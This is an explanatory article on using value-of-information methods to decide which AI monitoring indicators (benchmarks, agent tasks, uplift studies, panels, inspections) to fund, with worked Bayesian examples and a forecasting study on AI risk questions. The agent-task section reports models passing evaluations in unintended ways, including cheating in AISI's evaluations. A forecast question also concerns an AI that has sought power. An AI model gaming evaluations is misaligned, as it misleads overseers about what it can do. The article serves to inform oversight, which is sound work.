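# Value-of-information methods for allocating AI monitoring budgets

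## Monitoring budgets and the choices they force

Value-of-information methods estimate what a measurement is worth before anyone pays for it. They come from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, and assume that a measurement is valuable because it improves a later decision. Oil companies use them to decide whether to survey a field before drilling, and health economists use them to decide whether a drug needs another trial. AI monitoring raises the same problem. Governments, AI companies and independent institutes pay for many tests, trials, surveys and records that track what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, but no one has the money or staff for all of them.

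A repeated measurement or observation of this sort is an *indicator*. The set of indicators that one body pays for or relies on is its *indicator portfolio*.

### What the money buys

The cheapest indicator to repeat is usually an automated benchmark, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or problems and scores the answers. Much of this software is free, including Inspect, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect.

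In an agent task, the tester gives the model a working computer and a long job to finish on it, such as breaking into a practice network. In the summer of 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models. Agent tasks are harder to score than benchmarks because a model can pass in a way the designers never intended. In July 2026, AISI reported similar cheating in its own evaluations. When this happens, someone has to read through what the model did before trusting the score.

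In a human trial, researchers give some volunteers an AI system and the rest only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well the groups do at a task. When the task stands in for something dangerous, such as a step in making a pathogen, the trial is usually called a human uplift study. These trials come closer than benchmarks to measuring what regulators worry about, but they cost far more.

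Expert and forecasting panels collect judgments. A sponsor asks biologists, security engineers or practised forecasters how likely an event is to happen by a given date, then asks again a few months later. Incident records, such as the public AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm that has already happened. They describe real events, but they arrive late and miss harm that nobody reports.

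Inspections cover the company as well as the model. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Jacob Charnock and colleagues propose giving outside assessors employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The assessors would first examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what permissions and security controls it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

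Real monitoring portfolios span several fields as well as several methods. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested language models from 2022 to October 2025 in several areas that bear on security, including hacking.

### Who pays, and how much

AISI has the largest budget for which a public figure is easy to find. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government announced a further £120 million for the institute (about $161 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury gives that sum as a total, with no annual rate, so it can't simply be added to the £66 million.

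The same package also funds other kinds of monitoring. The government promised £10 million a year to study how AI is changing jobs, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put its funding at $11.0 million and the request for the 2027 fiscal year at $28.0 million. At the exchange rate above, AISI's regular budget is about eight times CAISI's current one. The increase was only a request when they presented it in June. It was part of a plan to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so more money for AI testing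 would have meant less for other work.

That month the House Science Committee also advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Allison Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. The lack of publication affects any estimate of what the centre's indicators are worth, because an unpublished result can still guide the White House but can't help a state legislator or a hospital deciding whether to use a model.

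In Europe the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Non-profits and specialist firms do some of the testing, and the companies themselves do a great deal of it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. That seems too strong given AISI's testing, though even AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. An indicator can therefore fail for lack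 of access even when its funding is secure.

AISI gives its £66 million budget as a single figure, and the NIST officials give CAISI's funding as a single line. Outsiders can't tell from either figure what one benchmark, panel or incident record costs, which they need to know to compare indicators by value for money.

### Building, running and keeping up

The cost of an indicator has three parts, and they differ a good deal between kinds.

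| Indicator | Building it | Running it | Keeping it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Writing and checking questions | Computing time | New questions when old ones leak or grow too easy |
| Agent tasks | A realistic test environment | Computing time; staff to read the transcripts | Repairs, and harder tasks |
| Human trial | Study design and ethical approval | Participants and supervisors | Close to a fresh trial for each new model |
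| Expert panel | Recruitment and question writing | Members' fees | Replacements for members who leave |
| Incident record | Categories and a reporting route | Staff to find and check reports | Recoding old cases when categories change |
| Inspection | Terms of access with the company | Assessors' salaries | Renegotiation as the company changes |

Some of the building cost can be shared. An international network of AI institutes, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Upkeep is harder to share or to avoid. A survey of models that stops at October 2025 provides little information about a model from the following autumn unless somebody runs the tests again.

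The split matters because money already spent should not count in a decision about what to do next. A hypothetical benchmark costs £400,000 to build, £5,000 for each model tested, and £100,000 a year to maintain. If it tests ten models a year, it costs £850,000 over three years. If the better decisions it leads to are worth £200,000 a year, it returns only £600,000 over that period and should not be built. But if it has already been built, it costs £150,000 a year to run and returns £200,000, so dropping it would be a mistake. An accountant who spread the building cost over the three years would see a charge of about £283,000 a year and might well cancel it.

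### More measurement, but which?

Several groups asked for more or better measurement in the autumn of 2026. Garcia and Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, want a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, pay them through fees that companies opt into, and assign an auditor to each audit so that developers cannot pick their own. Their four recommendations cover who does the auditing, to what standard and with whose money, but do not rank the possible audits by value. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026), from Oxford, argues for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI, and so for spending on measurement in general.

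AISI came nearer to setting priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate models. Daws (2026) covered it on 12 October in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. The guidance argues that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, particularly because risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It sets out the practices AISI considers most urgently needed, drawing on work with industry and with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. AISI does not seek to make any of these practices compulsory.

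Ranking items by urgency helps, but it isn't enough to set a budget, because the most urgent item may cost ten times as much as the next, or someone else may already be paying for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri address the second problem. They advise AISI to avoid overstretching its technical staff, to work where it can add something others cannot, and not to become a research funder. This is sensible advice about which body should do a job, but it doesn't help decide whether the job is worth doing.

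A budget holder who has read these proposals must still decide whether to *fund*, *duplicate* or *drop* each indicator. Funding means starting or continuing to pay for it. Duplicating means paying a second team, or using a second method, to measure the same thing. Dropping means spending the money elsewhere. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) support duplication. They ask every leading AI company to take in several evaluation organisations across the main areas of risk, and to let them disclose where their conclusions differ. The signatories don't say how many organisations are enough. The answer depends on what a second opinion adds to the first, which takes a little probability to work out.

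### The basic terms, with a car battery

A driver is about to take a long trip in a car with an old battery. Based on other batteries of that age, she estimates a 10 per cent chance that it is failing. This is her *prior*, the probability she assigns before seeing any test result. A new battery costs £100. If the old one is failing and she doesn't replace it, the breakdown will cost her £600.

The *expected loss* of a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Leaving the battery in has an expected loss of 0.1 × £600, or £60. Replacing it costs £100 for certain, so without more information she leaves it in.

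A garage offers to test her battery. The test flags 90 per cent of failing batteries, which is its *sensitivity*, and 20 per cent of sound ones, which is its *false-alarm rate*. Among 100 cars like hers, ten would have failing batteries, and the test would flag nine of them. The other 90 would have sound batteries, and the test would flag 18 of those. Only nine of the 27 flagged batteries would be failing, so a flag raises her probability of having a failing battery from 10 per cent to one in three, which is her *posterior*. Sound batteries so outnumber failing ones that the posterior is much lower than the 90 per cent sensitivity, though people often expect the two to be close.

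A one in three chance of failure is still enough to change her mind. Leaving a flagged battery in has an expected loss of £200, so she replaces it. After a clear result, the chance of failure is one in 73 and the expected loss is about £8, so she drives off. Across the 100 cars, drivers who follow the test buy 27 new batteries and suffer one breakdown, for an average loss of £33, compared with £60 without the test. The test is therefore worth up to £27 to her. She should refuse it at £40, even though it is a decent test. It would be worth nothing to her if she were going to replace the battery whatever the result.

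Suppose a second garage across the road uses the same meter and always gets the same reading. Its test, priced alone, is also worth £27, but the two together are worth £27, not £54, because the driver learns nothing new from the second reading. A driver who priced them separately would overpay. A driver who already subscribed to both could make a worse mistake. Reviewing them one at a time, she would find that each adds nothing to the other, and if she cancelled both for that reason, she would lose the whole £27. Two AI benchmarks that draw on the same pool of questions can be nearly as redundant.

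Valuing indicators one at a time can also make useful ones look worthless. Suppose the driver has no garage nearby and must rely on two weak signs, a slow start and dim headlights, each of which appears with 60 per cent of failing batteries and 40 per cent of sound ones. Either sign alone raises the probability that her battery is failing to about 14 per cent. Replacement pays only above one in six (£100 against £600), so she would still leave the battery in, and the sign alone is worth nothing. If the signs are independent given the battery's condition, seeing both raises the probability to 20 per cent, and she replaces it. The pair is worth £3.60, a small sum, but a review that scored each sign separately would have valued both at zero and dropped them.

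### Where the idea comes from

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out this arithmetic in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). To tell a decision maker how large a sample to take before drawing it, they averaged over all the results it might give. In their terms, the £50 the driver would pay to know her battery's condition for certain is the expected value of perfect information, and the £27 for the garage's fallible test is the expected value of sample information.

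Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, extended the idea beyond sampling in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. Claude Shannon's theory of communication had measured information by probabilities alone, regardless of what was at stake. Howard argued that a theory of value must include what the uncertainty costs the person who faces it, and he showed how to calculate what removing it is worth in money. He also showed that learning about several factors together can be worth more or less than the sum of what each is worth separately, even when the factors are independent.

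## Pricing a single indicator

To price an AI indicator as the driver priced her battery test, an analyst first has to name a decision that the indicator could change. Such decisions exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and other evaluations when they make highly consequential choices about releasing models. Once the analyst has picked a decision, the calculation takes six steps:

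1. List the actions open to the decision maker, the states the world might be in, and the loss from each action in each state.
2. Give each state a prior probability.
3. Estimate how often the test would give each result in each state. For two states and a yes-or-no test, these rates are the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.
4. For each result, work out the posterior and find the action with the lowest expected loss.
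5. Average those losses over the possible results, and subtract the average from the expected loss of the best action without the test. The difference is the expected value of sample information (EVSI).
6. Subtract what the test costs.

In symbols, let L(a, s) be the loss from action a in state s, and let x be the test result. E means an average weighted by probability, and minₐ means the lowest value that any available action gives. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) and the EVSI are then:

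EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ L(a, s)]

EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − Eₓ[minₐ E[L(a, s) | x]]

Both formulas start with the expected loss of the best action chosen now. For the EVPI, the decision maker learns the true state before choosing, so the minimum moves inside the average. For the EVSI, she learns only the test result x and chooses the best action given x, and the outer average runs over the possible results. The EVSI can't exceed the EVPI, because no test reveals more than the true state. Calculating the EVPI doesn't require error rates, so an analyst can reject any indicator that costs more than its EVPI before anyone studies its accuracy.

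### The safeguards example

In this hypothetical example, a regulator must decide whether to require safeguards on a new model that may have a dangerous capability. The regulator assigns a prior probability of 0.10 to the model being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss of $100 million. Safeguards cost $20 million whether or not the model is dangerous, and they avert the whole loss.

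Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.10 × $100 million, or $10 million. Safeguards cost a certain $20 million, so without further information the regulator would not use them. It would use them if the probability of danger rose above 20/100, or 0.20, its *action threshold*. If it knew whether the model was dangerous, it would pay for safeguards only when it was, at an expected cost of 0.10 × $20 million, or $2 million. The EVPI is therefore $10 million − $2 million = $8 million, and no indicator can be worth more than that for this decision.

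Test A has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Result of test A | Probability of result | Probability of danger given result | Best action | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 | 0.47 | Require safeguards | 0.17 × 20 = 3.4 |
| Negative | 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 | 0.024 | Release without them | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 |

The test reduces the expected loss from $10 million to $5.4 million, so its EVSI is $4.6 million. If the test costs $1 million to run, its net value is $3.6 million.

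A shortcut works when, as here, the regulator would do nothing without a test. Each dangerous model the test catches saves 80 (the loss of 100 minus 20 for safeguards), and each false alarm wastes 20, so one catch makes up for four false alarms. Test A is therefore worth 0.10 × 0.8 × 80 − 0.90 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.4 − 1.8 = 4.6.

That ratio follows from the action threshold alone. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, use the same relation in medicine. A doctor who prescribes statins above a 10 per cent risk of heart disease is willing to give the drug needlessly to up to nine patients to help one. This is useful for AI risk, where few officials would want to put a dollar figure on a catastrophe. An official who says only "I would insist on safeguards at 20 per cent" has set the ratio at four to one,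 and the analyst can then express the value of a test in false alarms avoided. Test A is worth 0.23 of a false alarm avoided for each model tested.

### Tests that change nothing

Suppose the regulator could instead buy a benchmark with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. The benchmark is informative, because a positive result raises the probability of danger from 10 to 15.6 per cent and a negative one lowers it to 7.4 per cent. But both figures are below the 20 per cent threshold, so the regulator releases the model without safeguards either way. Like the driver's dim headlights taken alone, the benchmark has an EVSI of zero.

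A positive result must be at least 2.25 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one to raise the regulator's probability of danger from 0.10 to its threshold of 0.20. The ratio is 8 for test A and 1.67 for the benchmark, so only test A can do this. *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* (Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues, 2024) notes that value-of-information studies in fields such as conservation and fisheries also frequently find that more data would not improve decisions much, contrary to most people's intuition.

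The value of a test also depends on the prior. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) set two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. If test A costs $1 million, the regulator's two thresholds are 4.5 and 50 per cent. The test is worth most, 11.2 before its cost, when the prior is 20 per cent, where the regulator has no preference between its two actions. Very small priors cause a separate difficulty for unprecedented events.

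In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz made the more general point that a small amount of information can be worth nothing, so its value at first rises faster than its quantity. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are only a few sensible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, and information that leaves the decision maker within the same range can't help.

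In the safeguards example, a test no better than a coin toss has a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent. Improving both rates by one percentage point at a time (to 51 and 49, then 52 and 48, and so on) adds no value for the first 19 points. Each further point adds about $260,000, up to the full $8 million for a perfect test. A sponsor who splits a budget equally between two half-developed tests could therefore end up with nothing useful, when the same money would have made one of them good enough to act on.

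Radner and Stiglitz noted that this depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer shows that if the decision maker gets each small quantity in the form most useful to her, even the first has value, and returns diminish from there. In the least useful form, the first small quantity is almost always worthless. Suppose a team of testers elicits a dangerous capability in only 1 per cent of the cases where it is present, but never raises a false alarm. Their work carries about 0.003 bits of Shannon information, less than a third of the worthless benchmark's 0.011. Yet it is worth $80,000 to the regulator, because when the testers do find the capability, the regulator knows for certain that it should act.

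Before rejecting a benchmark, an analyst should also check its cut-off, because most benchmarks give a score and someone chooses which scores count as positive. If a stricter cut-off lowered the worthless benchmark's sensitivity to 0.2 and its false-alarm rate to 0.05, the benchmark would be worth $0.7 million. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the usual threshold method overlooks this choice when it treats a graded medical test as a plain yes or no, and that doctors who follow the method test too little.

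### What a late warning is worth

So far we have assumed that the regulator gets the test result before release. Suppose instead that test A's result arrives when the model is already in use and safeguards can avert only half the loss. A true alarm then saves 50 − 20 = 30 instead of 80, while a false alarm still wastes 20. The value of the test falls from 4.6 to 0.10 × 0.8 × 30 − 1.8 = 0.6.

If a slightly longer delay meant that safeguards could avert less than 42.5 per cent of the loss, test A would be worth nothing, and the regulator would do best to ignore its alarms. Even a perfect test would be worth only 3 if its result came after half the loss had become unavoidable, so the regulator would do better with the fallible test A on time.

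*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compared two hypothetical toxicity tests for a chemical. One cost $5,000 and took a year. The other cost $5 million and took five years, but reduced uncertainty much further. The hypothetical regulator acts only when confident that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. When little was known about the chemical at the outset, the slow test would have been worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion if both had given instant results. After accounting for delay, the slow test was worth $23.1 billion and the quick one $28.9 billion. With less initial uncertainty, the slow test was worth more despite its delay, though the quick one still returned far more per dollar.

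They also modelled a regulator who weighs health costs against the cost of controls. In one scenario, the slow test left this regulator worse off than no test, because people were exposed for five more years while the regulator waited for the result. Waiting can do harm even when the result is free and the decision maker can ignore it. The same could happen with a human uplift study of an AI model if the regulator delays safeguards until the study is finished.

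### When one indicator is better for everyone

All these values depend on one regulator's prior and losses. An institute that publishes its results would prefer a ranking of indicators that holds for any prior and any set of losses. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking exists.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took up a definition from three other mathematicians. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, every set of expected losses that a person can reach with the other can also be reached with the first. By his theorem, the first is at least as good for every decision maker if someone who has only its results can imitate the second by scrambling them at random. Blackwell also proved the converse for two states, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended an existing proof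 for larger numbers of states to experiments with any number of outcomes. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) gives the modern statement that one experiment is at least as good as another in all decision problems exactly when the other is a noisier version of it.

The worthless benchmark is a noisier version of test A. Anyone who has test A's results can reproduce it by reporting "positive" with 56 per cent probability when test A is positive and 27 per cent probability when it is negative. So, cost aside, no one should ever prefer the benchmark to test A.

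For most pairs of tests, which one is worth more depends on the regulator. A wide-net test, for example, catches 95 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 30 per cent of safe ones. For the regulator in the example it is worth 2.2, less than half as much as test A. A second regulator has the same prior and the same safeguards, but would lose 1,000 from an unguarded dangerous release. Its action threshold is 2 per cent, so it requires safeguards unless a test result brings the chance of danger below that. A negative result from test A still leaves a 2.4 per cent chance, so test A is worth nothing to this regulator. A negative result from the wide-net test brings the chance down to 0.8 per cent. The regulator can then lift the safeguards 63.5 per cent of the time, which saves 12.7 on average but adds an expected loss of 5 from missed dangers, so the wide-net test is worth 7.7 to it.

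To compare indicators that give a graded score, the analyst plots each one's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every cut-off. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) confirms that if one indicator's curve is never below the other's, its user does at least as well however she weighs misses against false alarms. If the curves cross, as they do here, the better choice depends on the user, so an institute can't rank its indicators without saying whose decisions it has in mind. Indicators built for different purposes tend to make different mistakes, so the curves for an automated benchmark and an expert panel, for example, are likely to cross.

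### A worked use: which AI pilots to fund

Companies face a similar choice when they decide which uses of AI to try out. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the two formulas to this choice. The EVPI is the most that any trial could be worth, and the company compares the EVSI of a particular trial with its cost. Srivastava demonstrates the rule on invented cases, including three versions of an AI system that handles refunds.

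| Trial | Cost | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends refunds and staff decide | $80,000 | $157,000 | $151,000 | Fund it |
| AI issues refunds after staff approve them | $140,000 | $342,000 | $335,000 | Redesign the use first |
| AI issues refunds by itself | $200,000 | $89,000 | $86,000 | Don't run it |
| AI decides refunds, but nobody carries them out | $15,000 | not given | $0 | Run it only to learn about risk |

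The EVPI alone rules out the live trial of the autonomous system, because the trial costs more than perfect information would be worth. The approval-gated system has the highest EVSI, at $335,000, but its trial isn't worth that to the company, because under the company's risk rules no result could win approval for the system at its planned scale. An AI institute could similarly overvalue a test of a model that its government will allow on the market whatever the test finds.

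The trial run without real refunds, in the last row, measures errors but not earnings, so it has no value for the business decision, though it could show whether a later live trial would be safe. Srivastava recommends it for that reason but doesn't price the risk information, which is what a safety regulator would most want priced. Another of his calculations comes closer to doing so. Before expanding a system that would earn it $1.5 million, a company plants 59 unsafe requests to see how many its controls stop. With his assumed prior, the exercise is worth about $365,000, against an EVPI of $1.14 million. These inputs are all invented too, so his work shows that a company can apply the rule from start to finish, but it doesn't yet show that companies that apply it make better choices.

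### Many users, some with no decision yet

Critics can object that an analyst who prices a public indicator by what it does for one regulator will undervalue it. Insurers, hospitals, foreign ministries and journalists may also read a series that tracks the hacking ability of new models, and some of these readers have no decision to make.

The usual way to value an indicator is to add up its value over all its users and all their decisions. Health economists do this routinely. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, a study of treatments for a pituitary tumour, multiplies the value of perfect information for one patient by the number of patients over the useful life of the treatments. Tiny values can add up to large ones this way. Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated the value of a 1,000-patient study to check a formula that predicts death soon after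 a heart attack. The study's expected gain was about one extra correct high-risk classification per 1,000 patients, which comes to 806 a year across the United States.

Suppose the regulator publishes test A's results. A hundred hospital groups face the same choice, each with a hundredth of the regulator's stakes, so the test is worth 0.046 to each group and 4.6 to all of them. A foreign regulator has a one-in-four chance of facing the same decision at full stakes while the result is still current, which adds 1.15. With the first regulator's own 4.6, the total is 10.35.

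But that total may be too high. If the first regulator requires safeguards after every positive result, the hospitals are already protected and gain nothing from reading the result, so the total falls to 5.75. The value to some readers may also have to be subtracted, because news that a model is good at breaking into networks is useful to attackers.

Overlap between users can also change which indicators are worth having. Impalli, Bergland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance*, modelled two towns that could test their sewage for disease. Frequent testing at one site beat less frequent testing at both when enough people moved between the towns, the tests were accurate enough, and each site was expensive to set up. If two AI institutes read each other's results, they may do better with one indicator measured often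 than with two measured less often.

For users with no decision yet, the analyst can guess which decisions they are likely to face, as with the foreign regulator, or treat estimation as a decision in itself. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that the benefit of information may be a more precise estimate. An indicator then has some value to a ministry that only wants to know how fast hacking ability is growing. But that value is measured as a reduction in error, and nobody can add it to the 4.6 without first deciding what the reduction is worth in dollars.

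Summing answers the objection in principle, but it makes the method easier to abuse, because someone who wants to keep an indicator can always think of more users. A budget holder can guard against this by asking, for each user, which result would change what that user does and how likely the user is to act on it. According to *Improving the Value of Analysis for Biosurveillance*, disease surveillance succeeds only if data collection, analysis, sharing between organisations and action all work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that decision makers may override accurate findings from tests for dangerous capabilities because they have other priorities. If the regulator acts on only half of test A's alarms, the test's value falls from 4.6 to 2.3.

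Even a careful calculation of an indicator's value omits deterrence. A developer who knows that a test is coming may take more care beforehand. Srivastava gives a simple rule for when this happens. A risk-neutral person who gains G from undetected abuse, pays a penalty C if caught, and earns T by staying honest will cheat only if the chance of detection is below (G − T)/(G + C). With G = 2, C = 3 and T = 0.3, the threshold is 34 per cent.

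Suppose the prospect of test A leads developers to halve the chance that a model is dangerous, from 0.10 to 0.05. The regulator's expected loss falls from 10 to 3.7, so the test is worth 6.3 (ignoring what the extra care costs the developers). An analyst who arrived later, saw that only 5 per cent of models were dangerous and applied the EVSI formula would value the test at 1.3. The better the test deters developers from producing dangerous models, the less it seems to be worth, so a budget holder might well cancel it after some years of clean results.

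Public trust is even harder to include in the price. *A Value-Driven Framework For The Evaluation Of Biosurveillance Systems* criticizes evaluators for concentrating on technical qualities such as sensitivity and neglecting others, such as transparency, that are difficult to measure. A published test may give people good reason to believe a regulator who calls a model safe, but if the regulator would have released the model anyway, the EVSI is zero because the test changes no action. An analyst could count distrust as another loss, but she would need a figure for it. Without one, she can only list trust beside the price and let the budget holder judge its value.

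## Estimating an indicator's worth from expert forecasts

Test A had a known sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Few AI indicators do, because measuring those rates requires running the test on models known to be dangerous and models known to be safe, and nobody has such a collection for most of the dangers that worry regulators. An analyst can ask forecasters instead. She describes an event that the indicator would detect, such as a laboratory finding that a model can copy itself to other computers, and asks each forecaster how likely the final outcome is now, how likely the event is, and how likely the outcome would be if the event happened.

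The fourth number, the belief if the event doesn't happen, follows from the other three because the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Suppose a forecaster puts the outcome at 10 per cent, the event at 17 per cent, and the outcome after the event at 47 per cent. Without the event, the forecaster's belief must be (0.10 − 0.17 × 0.47)/0.83, or 2.4 per cent. These are the same figures as test A's, obtained here without error rates.

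### Scoring a change of belief

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, used answers of this kind to score possible indicators of AI risk. Their score measures how far a forecaster expects to change her mind. Write p for her current belief and q for her belief after she learns whether the event happened. The calculation has three steps:

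1. For each of the two answers, find the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities: q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It is zero if the belief stays put and grows as the belief moves.
2. Multiply each divergence by the probability of that answer, and add the two.
3. Divide by the most that any question could score, which is what an oracle would score by revealing the outcome itself. This maximum is the entropy of the outcome: −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

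A positive result from test A raises the belief from 10 to 47 per cent, a divergence of 0.646 bits. A negative result lowers it to 2.4 per cent, a divergence of 0.065 bits. The average divergence, weighted by the probability of each result, is about 0.163 bits. Test A's score is this average divided by the entropy of a 10 per cent chance, which is 0.469 bits, giving 35 per cent.

McCaslin and colleagues call the result of the second step "value of information" and the final figure "percentage of maximum VOI". These names are unfortunate because neither figure involves a decision or a loss. The division in the third step lets them compare forecasters with very different starting beliefs, but it hides how much those beliefs differ. A score of 5 per cent equals 0.033 bits for a forecaster who starts at 17 per cent and 0.0013 bits for one who starts at 0.25 per cent.

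### Belief change and decision value

Test A's EVSI is 57.5 per cent of the EVPI, well above its 35 per cent on the belief measure. The figures differ because the divergence includes every change in belief, while the EVSI includes only changes that cross the action threshold and weights them by the expected gain from changing the decision.

They can also rank indicators differently. The wide-net test, which catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and flags 30 per cent of safe ones, scores 27 per cent on belief change, below test A. The regulator in the safeguards example would agree with that order. The second regulator, which would lose ten times as much from a dangerous release, gains nothing from test A and 7.7 from the wide-net test. Both regulators have the same prior, so the belief measure gives them the same ranking, which is wrong for the second regulator.

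The wording of the final outcome can distort the score even more. Suppose the analyst asks forecasters whether the model will cause a disaster, when she means to ask whether it is dangerous. The forecasters know that the regulator will require safeguards after a positive result, so they put the chance of disaster at zero in that case and at 2.4 per cent after a negative one. Test A's score drops from 35 per cent to just under 4, and a positive result now lowers the forecast chance of disaster. A warning that people act on will look uninformative about harm because their response prevents the harm. The analyst can avoid this by asking about the danger itself, or by telling forecasters to assume that nobody responds.

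The first problem is also easy to fix, at least in principle. The forecasters have already given the probability of each result and what they would believe after seeing it, both of which the EVSI formula needs. The analyst only has to add a decision and its losses.

### What the 2024 study found

McCaslin and colleagues first interviewed 24 people for an hour each: 21 specialists in AI or in risks to human survival, and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The interviews concerned the risk that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Interviewers asked for events that would change the interviewee's estimate of that risk and were each at least 10 per cent likely to happen by a given date, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions. A team of writers then turned the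 ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. In later surveys, they spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 of those questions and ten popular AI questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Seven of the eight answered the follow-up survey, which included most of the popular questions. Eleven worried experts each answered a few questions chosen at random.

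| Event | By | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
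| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and cheaply | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Heavy AI spending, with alignment hard and politicians inattentive | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The best popular question, on whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superhuman AI, scored 0.28 per cent with the superforecasters. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = .10).

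The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor. Users of forecasting sites pick questions they find interesting, and the researchers concede that a deliberate search for informative questions should do better. The superforecasters' own quick answers had also helped to choose most of the interview questions in the comparison. Although the interview questions did better as a group, no difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant. A funder could reasonably conclude that interviews are a good way to find candidate indicators, but the study doesn't justify funding the first indicator in the table ahead of the fourth.

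One superforecaster's answer shows how fragile the ranking is. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent and the chance of AI shutting people out of ordinary life, the event in the table's second row, at 0.5 per cent. If that event happened, their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10 per cent. Half of their total risk therefore came from this event, and the question scored 25 per cent. Without that answer, the published average of 3.55 per cent would fall to about 0.5 per cent, and the advantage of the 2030 questions would fall from nine-fold to about six-fold. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group, which is a fair reason to keep it but a poor reason to rely on the average.

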